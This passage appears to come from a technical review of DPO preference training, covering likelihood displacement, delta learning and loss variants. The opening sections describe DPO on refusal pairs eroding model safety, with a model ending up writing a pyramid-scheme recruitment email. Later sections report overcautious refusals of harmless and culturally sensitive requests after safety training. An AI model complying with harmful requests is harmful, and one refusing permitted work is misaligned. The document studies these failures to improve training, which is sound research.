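DPO made both models much less safe. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The preferred responses' average log-probability fell by 48 for Llama and 59 for Gemma. Nothing in this training rewarded helpfulness, which often trades off against safety.

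In one example, a prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original responses, one beginning "I cannot write an email" and the other "I can't help you", both refused and ended by offering other help. After training, the model wrote the email. The pair contained almost no information about safety because it only showed which wording of a refusal to prefer. The reward model's choices don't seem to have caused the harm, because breaking ties at random gave similar results.

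When Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs with two refusals and on pairs with two non-refusals, the refusal rate dropped in both cases. The result for two refusals is stronger evidence of catastrophic displacement, because in pairs with two non-refusals the preferred response itself answers an unsafe request, so training also pushes the model directly towards such answers.

### Pairs sampled from the model itself

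These pairs were on-policy, in the sense that each model generated its own responses just before training. Ren and Sutherland's softmax analysis links the most severe squeezing to off-policy data, but the refusal experiment shows that training on a model's own samples can still do harm.

This result is partly consistent with the softmax analysis. When a training step lowers the probability of a likely output, the lost probability goes mainly to other likely outputs. Before training, Gemma complied with about a fifth of the unsafe prompts and Llama with about a quarter, so compliant answers were among the likely alternatives to a refusal. But the analysis doesn't explain why the preferred refusal didn't gain the probability that the rejected one lost.

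The wording of the pairs suggests that shared features matter here. In another example, both of Gemma's refusals began "I cannot provide". Training raises the probability of this opening for one response and lowers it for the other, so the two effects cancel. Yet the trained model no longer began with a refusal, so the change must have carried over from later parts of the responses or from other prompts.

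Sampling once before training also differs from sampling throughout. If the researchers had drawn new responses as the refusal rate fell, more pairs would have contained a harmful answer for the judge to reject, which would probably have pushed the model back towards refusing. A fixed set of pairs can't provide that correction, even if they were all on-policy at the start.

The problem could become more common as models get safer, because a model that refuses nearly every unsafe request will mostly produce pairs of refusals. Razin and colleagues note that developers sometimes run DPO in several rounds, each starting from a model that already has some alignment training. In safety training, later rounds would then contain more of these nearly identical pairs unless developers removed them.

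### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues compared three ways to prevent the drop in refusals:

- They added an SFT term to the DPO loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response.
- They replaced the models' own responses with human-labelled ones from SORRY-Bench, which came from a range of other models. Every pair had one refusal and one non-refusal.
- They kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, meaning those whose two responses overlapped least in the model's internal representations.

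The table gives the change in the preferred responses' average log-probability, along with what happened to refusals.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO, lowest-scoring 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

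Filtering worked with fewer than 20 pairs and raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept, so discarding most of the data was better than training on all of it.

In the filtered runs, the preferred refusals still lost a lot of probability, in Gemma's case almost as much as in the runs that made the model unsafe. Yet the model refused more often, so the lost probability presumably went to other refusals. A fall in the preferred response's log-probability is therefore a poor measure of safety, and developers need to check what the model writes.

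It is also unclear how much the CHES score itself contributed. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs with two responses of the same type, so the filter mostly selected pairs with a real difference in safety, which the judge's labels already identify. A comparison with a filter based only on those labels would show whether the score adds anything. The human-labelled pairs prevented the drop without CHES filtering, which is some evidence that a clear contrast is enough. But those pairs also came from other models, and training on them used a learning rate five times lower, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contrast.

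### When DPO makes models refuse more

The refusal experiment used two small models, a few hundred prompts and a single training goal. Razin and colleagues also chose the largest learning rate that still reduced the loss, which probably made the changes bigger than they would be at a lower rate. They don't claim the result is universal, and they point out that DPO has often improved models' general ability to follow instructions. Many answers to a general instruction can be good, so displacement may often be harmless there.

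Later work on safety training found the opposite outcome. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, applied SFT and then DPO to base models from eight families, using safety preference pairs from the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. DPO greatly reduced harmful answers on four sets of malicious prompts, including SORRY-Bench, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests and lowered the quality of their answers. In the Gemma-2 run they tracked, the likelihood of the preferred responses still fell markedly.

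Displacement can thus accompany either too few refusals or too many, and the pairs are a likely reason for the difference. PKU-SafeRLHF's pairs should differ in safety more often, because the two responses weren't both sampled from a model that already refuses. This is a guess, since the two studies also used different starting models and training settings.

An ordinary DPO stage can also increase refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examines how safety training suppresses answers about culture. In OLMo-32B, refusals of culturally sensitive questions rose after SFT, again after DPO, and again in the final model. When the final model did answer, it was also more accurate than the base model.

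A higher refusal rate on unsafe prompts isn't enough to call a remedy successful, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. *DOG-DPO* (2026), which selects a small subset of safety pairs for training, therefore also tests its models on 250 safe prompts and a general knowledge benchmark. The refusal rates for the three remedies above came only from unsafe prompts, so they don't show whether the best remedy also made the models overcautious.

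### What makes a useful pair

On-policy pairs can work well for safety. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources of pairs for six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 safety prompts. The models complied least often with harmful requests in a separate test when both responses in each training pair were their own, with a reward model picking the best and worst of several samples. Pairs that set a stronger model's answer against the model's own gave the worst safety results, although performance on general tasks hardly differed.

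Wang and colleagues attribute this to superficial cues. When GPT-4o's answers were the preferred responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple classifier could easily tell preferred from rejected responses. The model could reduce the loss by learning GPT-4o's style instead of what makes an answer safe.

This seems to conflict with the refusal experiment, where the model's own pairs did harm and pairs from other models didn't. The difference may come from how the pairs were selected. Picking the best and worst of several samples should produce a bigger difference in safety than ranking just two, particularly if most samples are refusals. In the human-labelled pairs, both responses came from a mix of models, so a model's style was a less reliable clue to which response was better. Both results fit the view that the two responses should differ clearly in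 safety and little in anything else.

However, filtering throws away most of the data. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that pairs with similar responses still contain useful information and that the problem lies in applying a margin-based loss to them. Their method, ComPO, uses pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model. It makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change raises the preferred response's likelihood and lowers the rejected one's. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update.

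Unlike the DPO loss, this check doesn't count a wider margin as progress if both responses have become less likely. Chen and colleagues report better results than existing methods on models from five families, including higher win rates after adjusting for response length. Those win rates measure general answer quality, so a harder test would be applying ComPO to the pairs of refusals that made Llama and Gemma comply and checking whether the models then refuse more often.

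## Training with and without the downward push

DPO's downward push on rejected responses can also lower the probability of good ones, but models trained without it often perform worse. Tajwar and colleagues compared methods that lower the probability of rejected responses with methods that only imitate good ones. They expected the result to depend on whether the starting model already gives good responses a high probability, so they designed tasks that vary this.

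### Good answers in likely and unlikely regions

The simplest task is a bandit problem in which a tiny transformer with 0.9 million parameters writes ten tokens and receives a reward. The vocabulary has 100 tokens, numbered 0 to 99, and the starting model favours those near 15. Each token's reward depends on its distance from a peak, which is at 70 in one version and at 20 in the other. The reward for token 15 is therefore almost zero when the peak is at 70, but about 0.78 out of 1 when it is at 20.

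Every method used a fixed set of samples from the starting model. Best-of-N trains the model to imitate the best of ten samples for each prompt, while reward-weighted regression (RWR) trains it to imitate all of them, with more weight on the better ones. Of these three methods, only IPO has a negative gradient. It produced a better policy than the other two, though its lead over RWR was smaller when the peak was at 20.

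The most direct test added a term to best-of-N training that lowered the log-probability of the nine samples that weren't the best. This greatly improved the results in both versions and brought them level with IPO's. The samples and the upward push stayed the same, so the downward push must have caused the improvement. But the researchers had to stop pushing a response down once its probability fell below a threshold, because otherwise the loss could fall without limit.

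The advantage isn't universal. When responses were only one token long and the peak was at 20, plain best-of-N training did better than IPO.

### Response length and real preference data

Tajwar and colleagues then trained language models on preferences about length, and compared DPO with SFT on the preferred responses alone.

| Task | Preferred response | Good responses under the starting model | Result |
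|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | The shorter one | Unlikely | DPO much better |
| Skewed length | The shorter one, with 95% of the responses cut to short random lengths | Unlikely | DPO much better |
| Mode length | The one closer to 203 tokens, the dataset's average | Likely | About equal |

DPO also did better on real preference data. With Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, it raised the score from a separate reward model much more than SFT on the preferred responses did.

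Judges tend to prefer longer responses than the starting model usually writes, so Tajwar and colleagues treat real preference data as a case where good responses are unlikely. The evidence that training works equally well with or without the downward push when good responses are already likely therefore comes from the artificial tasks.

### Sampling during training

On-policy sampling brought a separate gain. Drawing smaller batches more often from the current model, with the total amount of data fixed, improved results on the minimum and skewed length tasks but made little difference on the mode length task. A reward model trained on the existing preference data scored the new samples, so they added no human judgements.

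Tajwar and colleagues also combined the two by repeatedly sampling responses from the current model, ranking them with the reward model and training on the resulting pairs. The table shows the bandit version with its peak at 70, where higher reward is better, and two length tasks, where shorter responses are better. They used IPO as the contrastive method in the bandit and DPO in the length tasks.

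| Method | Downward push | New samples | Bandit reward | Minimum length | Skewed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO, fixed data | Yes | No | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| RWR | No | Yes | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| DPO or IPO, new samples | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

On-policy DPO performed best or tied for best on every task. It converged in 0.4 hours on the minimum length task, compared with 4.8 hours for PPO and 15.5 hours for RWR. Several of the length results varied widely between runs, so the ranking of the other methods is less certain.

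### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Tajwar and colleagues explain both gains through the direction of the KL divergence. Let *q* be the distribution that training aims for and *p* the model's current distribution. Minimising the forward divergence, *D*(*q* ‖ *p*), is called mode-covering because it raises every response that the target favours. Minimising the reverse divergence, *D*(*p* ‖ *q*), is mode-seeking because it tends to concentrate on good responses that the model already finds likely. If the logits are free to move independently, one gradient step changes them by

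$$\text{forward:}\quad \Delta z_i = \eta\,(q_i - p_i)$$

$$\text{reverse:}\quad \Delta z_i = \eta\,p_i\left[\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

The reverse update includes the factor *p*ᵢ, so it has little effect on a response that the model rarely gives. In this invented example, A and B are equally good answers, C is a bad one, and η is 1.

| Response | Target | Before | After a forward step | After a reverse step |
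|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The reverse step takes more probability from the bad answer but moves most of it to A. The forward step raises B's probability more. Both would eventually reach the target, but developers usually stop training well before that.

Tajwar and colleagues prove that on-policy reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL divergence, while imitation of fixed samples minimises a forward one. DPO on fixed data does not exactly minimise either, but they still class it as mode-seeking because it shifts probability from rejected responses disproportionately to responses that are already likely.

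### When the push raises the preferred response

Their Lemma 6.2 applies to any update that moves the parameters by η(*c*₁*g*⁺ − *c*₂*g*⁻), where *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ are the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities. Setting *c*₂ to zero removes the downward push. By the lemma, for any model, some choice of pairs makes the margin at least as large with the push as without it. The lemma also includes the earlier result that the push can't leave the preferred responses less likely if the average inner product of the two gradients stays at or below zero throughout training.

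A suitable rejected response always exists. Because probabilities sum to one, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over all responses, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Its inner product with *g*⁺ therefore also averages to zero, so it can't be positive for every response.

However, the lemma doesn't guarantee that a real dataset contains such responses. Razin and colleagues found that the feature vectors of different responses nearly always had positive inner products, which suggests that the gradients often overlap.

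DPO can help even when the preferred response loses probability. In the AlpacaFarm run, both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely, yet DPO improved the reward more than SFT did. The gain presumably came from good responses outside the training pairs.

### When concentration helps and when it does harm

Tajwar and colleagues see an advantage in the same concentration of probability that Ren and Sutherland call squeezing. Whether it helps depends on the quality of the responses that gain probability. If the most likely alternative to a rejected answer is good, pushing the rejected answer down improves the model. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the likely alternatives included harmful answers, and the model became less safe.

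The effect of the downward push also depends on where the rejected responses come from. In the bandit, they came from the starting model, so many were bad responses that it often gave. Pushing these down frees a lot of probability, and the upward push on better samples helps direct where it goes. But if the model would almost never write a rejected response, pushing that response down mainly raises the probability of responses the model already favours, whether they are good or bad.

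### Learning from two weak responses

The preferred response may not need to be very good if the difference between the two responses carries useful information. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, the "delta", even when imitating the preferred one would make the model worse.

They first filtered UltraFeedback to keep only responses from models weaker than the Llama models they wanted to train. In another test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama learned to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter one, so it never saw a preferred response better than its own. *Olmo 3* reports a similar comparison on reasoning data. The table gives average benchmark scores, which aren't comparable between the Llama and Olmo rows because the benchmarks differ.

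| Model trained | Training pairs | Before | SFT on preferred | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Weak UltraFeedback responses | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weak UltraFeedback responses | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Its own over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B development model | Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

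In every row, SFT on the preferred responses made the model worse and DPO made it better. When Geng and colleagues reversed the preferences in the test that used the model's own responses, the score fell to 63.2, so preference training alone doesn't explain the gain.

In a more artificial experiment, DPO pushed a model far beyond its training data because the preference pairs taught it whether to write more or fewer bold headings, but not how many. A Llama model that normally averaged 5.9 bold headings per response averaged 4.4 after SFT on responses with three. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the preference was reversed, it averaged 1.1. When both responses in each pair had three headings, it averaged 6.1, almost the same as before training.

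### Replacing strong models with a quality gap

Geng and colleagues then tested whether weak pairs could replace an expensive dataset. Tülu 3, an open set of models and training data, uses responses from strong models and preference labels from GPT-4o, which cost about $10,000. The researchers kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but paired responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B and always labeled the 3B response as preferred. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Relabeling the pairs with GPT-4o gave 62.9, so model size was a good enough guide to quality in this experiment.

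They built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models to find out how large the gap must be. Performance rose as the gap widened to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point quality scale, then levelled off.

Two datasets made the model worse. Their preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and their rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. Training lowered the likelihood of both responses. Geng and colleagues suggest that the rejected responses were so much better than the trained model's own that lowering their likelihood suppressed good behaviour.

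### Why the difference can be enough

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression with two labels. Two teachers label each example, and the student is trained to prefer the better teacher's label. When the teachers agree, the upward and downward pushes cancel, so the student learns only from examples where they disagree. On average, its parameters move towards the better teacher's and away from the worse one's.

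The better teacher is more closely aligned with the truth, so the difference between the two teachers points partly towards the truth, even if both are worse than the student. For example, suppose a student is 80% accurate and its teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 input dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student, because the teachers' errors rarely line up with the student's in that many dimensions.

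The proof shows why a difference between weak responses can be informative, but it uses only two labels, so any probability taken from one must go to the other. It therefore can't address squeezing, which needs at least three possible responses.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a related result for any number of responses. If the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π⁺ and π⁻, the DPO loss is lowest when

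$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, a response that is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones has its probability multiplied by about 1,000 before normalisation. The multiplier is the same whether the response is common or rare in the dataset. The formula assumes that training reaches the minimum, and it can't be used to predict what happens to responses in neither set, such as one with 81 headings.

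*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) uses a similar relation to work out which responses to reject if the preferred ones come from the reference model. In theory, a small difference between the two sets can change a response's probability a lot. With β at 0.1, a response that should become ten times likelier needs to be only about 20% rarer among the rejected responses than among the preferred ones, before normalisation.

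### Delta learning in open models

In *Olmo 3*, the preferred responses came from a model that scored 83.2 on the benchmarks, compared with 70.3 for the model in training. The developers suspect that SFT on these responses did harm because the responses were still worse than the examples the model had already learned from. DPO especially improved mathematics and coding, but the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

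The DPO model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, with a final average of 74.1 against 71.9 without the DPO stage, each from a single run. Its output distribution was more concentrated (lower in entropy) than the SFT model's, yet it was more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in up to 32 attempts.

The recipe doesn't always work on other models without changes. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, DPO on the Olmo 3 pairs initially made Instella-MoE worse than its SFT checkpoint. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. DPO helped once the developers turned off the mechanisms that balance the load between those parts.

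In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found that preference data from a single pair of models gave worse results than data from many models. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on its original preference data, which contains responses from many models ranked by a judge, and on versions that each used responses from one larger and one smaller model. The original data raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 on average. Single-pair data also gave worse results when they trained six other models.

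They attribute this to differences in style. If a feature appears in a share *p*⁺ of the larger model's responses and *p*⁻ of the smaller model's, a classifier that sees only this feature can identify the preferred response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p^+ - p^-|$$

For example, if the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred response 75% of the time. More data doesn't remove this shortcut, but adding more models reduced the problem for most of the trained models, even without a judge.

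These results are hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' finding that a single pair of Qwen models worked as well as the original preference data for training OLMo-2-7B-SFT. The larger trained model may explain the difference, but neither study isolates the effect of model size.

### How much the preferred response's quality matters

Theoretical analyses differ on whether the preferred or the rejected response matters more. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives that training is more sensitive to the preferred response and discards pairs in which that response is poor. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response can dominate the loss.

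Pan and colleagues tested this with the same Tülu 3 SFT model as Geng and colleagues. A reward model sorted the responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five levels of quality. Improving the preferred response from low quality to the best raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 25.8 to 36.5 when the rejected response was always the worst. Rejecting a high-quality response instead of the worst one lowered the score only from 36.5 to 33.6 when the preferred response was always the best.

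They also tested the effect of the preferred responses' quality separately from the effect of the gap between preferred and rejected responses. Better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred responses stayed the same.

This is strong evidence that preferred responses matter on AlpacaEval 2, but the effect was smaller on most of the other benchmarks. Even training on pairs of low-quality and worst responses doubled the starting score of 12.7, as delta learning would predict. Training on Geng and colleagues' weak Qwen pairs produced a score of 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, so a high score doesn't require preferred responses from a strong model.

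Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO is almost the same as SFT if the preferred responses stay fixed and every rejected response is a new sample from the current model. Gradients on the model's own samples average to zero, so the downward pushes largely cancel when β is small. Tajwar and colleagues' on-policy DPO avoids this because it ranks the samples and rejects the worse ones.

The table compares three ways of training on the best UltraFeedback responses.

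| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, new samples rejected | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, worst responses rejected | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

Training against unranked samples from the model added little to SFT, as the proof predicts. Training against the worst responses hardly changed the AlpacaEval 2 score, but it added 3 to 5 points on tests of knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and truthfulness (TruthfulQA). Pan and colleagues ran the last comparison in a separate experiment, so differences in training settings could account for some of the gain.

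## Changes to training that soften the downward push

Researchers have proposed many changes to DPO that keep its downward push but limit the side effects. CHES filtering and on-policy sampling change the training data. Other methods change the order of training, the loss or the optimizer, and they also test explanations of what causes the side effects. For example, if squeezing makes the preferred response less likely, making the rejected response more likely before DPO begins should help. If the problem is that the loss constrains only the difference between the two log-probabilities, adding a term that constrains their level should help.

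### Training on rejected responses first

Ren and Sutherland tested the squeezing explanation by adding the rejected responses to the SFT data. The model first learns both responses to each prompt as good examples, then goes through ordinary DPO, which must undo part of that learning. The added SFT makes the rejected responses more likely before DPO pushes them down, and in the softmax analysis, a downward push does less damage to other outputs when its target is likely.

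In one experiment, Qwen1.5-1.8B was trained on 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH, with two epochs of SFT and up to six of DPO. Both versions of SFT raised the preferred response's likelihood by almost the same amount. In the extended version, the tracked responses lost likelihood more slowly during DPO. The top tokens' likelihood dropped when DPO began and ended well below its level in the usual pipeline, as the squeezing account predicts.

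Two judge models then compared the two versions' answers to about 1,000 test questions. The table shows how often each judge preferred the extended version.

| DPO epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The extended version was slightly worse before DPO but better afterwards. Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate answers, such as endless repetition, from the comparison. The extended version produced fewer of these, so its advantage may be larger than the table shows. However, it had also trained on twice as many responses during SFT, which could account for some of the gain.

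In Mouiche and Bahi's runs with Pythia-410M on the same dataset, the extended SFT did not reduce the drop in the preferred response's log-probability, which was 12.20 with it and 11.90 without it. It did reduce the drop for unrelated responses, from 27.55 to 20.27.

One possible explanation is that the extended SFT weakens squeezing, which affects nearly every response, but does little about the overlap between the two gradients in a pair, which particularly affects the preferred response. The better answers in Ren and Sutherland's test could then have come from responses outside the training pairs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the preferred response also fell more slowly in their runs. The two studies' models also differ in family and size, and Mouiche and Bahi describe the change as additional supervised training, which may not match the original recipe. Their figures for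 this run are also inconsistent, since the reported falls for the preferred and rejected responses imply a margin gain of 11.06, but they give 8.86.

Zhang and colleagues also use rejected captions in SFT, for a vision-language model. Leaving them out of this stage lowered the model's score on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, from 142.6 to 138.9. They say including rejected captions is meant to stop them from becoming too unlikely, but their formula penalises the model only when those captions are too likely. The result therefore isn't evidence for or against raising the probability of rejected responses before training against them.

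### Holding up the preferred response

A more direct remedy adds the SFT loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\right]$$

The coefficient γ sets the weight of the extra term. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which the preferred and rejected gradients have squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5. It compares an ordinary DPO step with one that adds an SFT term and two that multiply the rejected gradient by a factor below 1.

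| Step | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| DPO with an SFT term, weight 0.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| Rejected gradient × 0.8 | 0 | −2.2 | +2.2 |
| Rejected gradient × 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

The SFT term makes the preferred response more likely, but it also makes the rejected one more likely because their gradients overlap, so the margin between them grows less. An SFT term was one of the remedies that prevented the fall in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

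The extra term teaches the model to imitate the preferred responses, whatever their quality. With pairs of weak responses like Geng and colleagues', it would probably bring back some of the harm that SFT did.

Pal and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in *Smaug*. It adds a penalty only when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

Cal-DPO gives both responses a target. Let *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ be the changes in the preferred and rejected log-probabilities since the reference model. In the version that Mouiche and Bahi tested, the loss for one pair is

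$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta (r^+ - r^-)\right) + \left(r^+ - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(r^- + \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β at 0.1, the squared terms pull the preferred response towards a gain of 5 and the rejected one towards a loss of 5. On held-out pairs, Pythia-410M's preferred responses gained 1.03 on average and the rejected ones lost 6.74. This supports the under-specification account, since the preferred response stopped falling once the loss set a target for it. But that target is the same for every pair, even if one preferred response is excellent and another barely adequate.

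### Scaling down the rejected term

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's part of the DPO loss by a factor *f* between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,(r^+ - f\,r^-)\right)\right]$$

This small change removes the ambiguity in the DPO loss. If both log-probabilities fall by the same amount *k*, the quantity in the inner brackets shrinks by (1 − *f*)*k*, so the loss rises. The earlier example compared two results with the same DPO loss. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses changed by +7 and −7 in one, and by −12 and −26 in the other. With *f* at 0.9, the losses are 0.23 and 0.28, so the loss is now lower for the result in which the preferred response became more likely.

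Yang and colleagues also derive when setting *f* below 1 makes ranking worse. Compared with a DPO step, a small step with *f* below 1 leaves the preferred response more likely if the inner product of the preferred and rejected gradients is positive. It also makes the model rank pairs less accurately if the rejected gradient's squared norm exceeds that inner product. For Llama 3-8B after SFT, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, and the condition for worse ranking held for 81.7%. Most pairs therefore involve a trade-off between likelihood and margin.

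In training runs with Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, lowering *f* from 0.95 to 0.5 made the preferred responses more likely but reduced ranking accuracy. Even at 0.99, the distribution of preferred log-probabilities shifted visibly upwards, while ranking accuracy hardly changed. At 1.05, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text, probably because the formula with *f* above 1 lets the model reduce the loss simply by making both responses less likely.

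In *MaPPO*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set the factor separately for each pair rather than using one value for all pairs. The factor is the gap between the two responses' reward-model scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the loss barely pushes the rejected response down when the two are almost equally good. They derive this from a Bayesian estimate that uses the reward gap as prior knowledge. But they choose the prior to produce this simple formula, and the prior can exceed 1, so the support for the method comes from experiments rather than the derivation.

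In one example, the question is how many minutes a printer needs to print 200 pages at 17 pages per minute. Both responses give the correct answer, 12, and their reward scores are 0.95 and 0.91.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | −14.3 | −43.4 | 29.1 |
| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 | 321.7 |
| After MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 | 310.7 |

MaPPO kept the preferred answer likely, with almost the same margin as DPO, but the rejected answer, which is just as correct, still fell by 278. A reward gap of 0.04 would give this pair's own downward push very little weight, so most of the fall probably came from training on other pairs, as in Ren's account of how pushes accumulate across a dataset. If so, weighting pairs separately can't fully protect a good rejected response.

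Lan and colleagues tested larger text models than most studies of this problem have. They sampled eight responses per prompt from each model and paired the best with the worst. The table shows the percentage of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons each model won against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length.

| Model | DPO | MaPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.7 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.0 | 38.2 |
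| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.5 | 28.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 30.6 |

The gains are large, but MaPPO uses how much better the winning response scored, while DPO uses only which response won. A comparison that used the same factor for every pair, equal to the average reward gap, would show how much of the gain comes from weakening the downward push and how much from the extra information. MaPPO also needs a reward score for both responses, which takes little extra work if a reward model already ranks the pairs but more if humans ranked them.

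### Setting a limit on the gain

IPO aims for a margin of a fixed size. Its loss for one pair, as Mouiche and Bahi state it, is

$$\left(r^+ - r^- - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO's gradient reaches zero once the margin between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses has grown by 1/(2β), and beyond that point training shrinks the margin. DPO's gradient gets smaller as the margin grows but never reaches zero. IPO's loss still depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it doesn't rule out likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response also becomes less likely.

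*Rethinking DPO* proposes Bounded-DPO, which limits how much training can reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely. It replaces that response's probability in the loss with a weighted average of its probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. With equal weights, the average can't fall below half the reference probability, so *r*⁻ in the loss can't go below −0.69. Near that limit, lowering the response's probability further barely reduces the loss, so the downward push fades.

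### A gate that closes for unlikely responses

According to the squeezing account, the most harmful pushes are those against responses that are already unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi designed Gate-DPO to weaken those pushes in particular. It multiplies *r*⁻ by a gate *g* that depends on the rejected response's current probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Gate}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,(r^+ - g\,r^-)\right)\right], \qquad g = \sigma\!\left(\alpha\,(s - \tau)\right)$$

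In the sequence-level version, *s* is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The threshold τ is 0.10 and the steepness α is 50. When the mean is 0.20, the gate, *g*, is 0.99, so the response gets nearly the normal push. The gate falls to 0.50 at a mean of 0.10, 0.08 at 0.05 and 0.007 near zero. Training treats *g* as a constant when it computes each gradient, so updates can't lower the loss by changing the gate.

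The token-level version sets *s* to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, which can reveal a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise ordinary response. It still applies one gate to the whole response. Because its threshold is only 0.005, the gate never falls below 0.44.

The gate also strengthens the upward push, because it slows the growth of the margin in the loss. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred response's log-probability hasn't changed and the rejected response's has fallen by 50. Under DPO, both pushes then have a weight of 0.007. With a gate of 0.1, the margin in the loss grows by only 5, so the upward push has a weight of 0.38. The downward push has a tenth of that weight, 0.038, which is still more than five times its weight under DPO.

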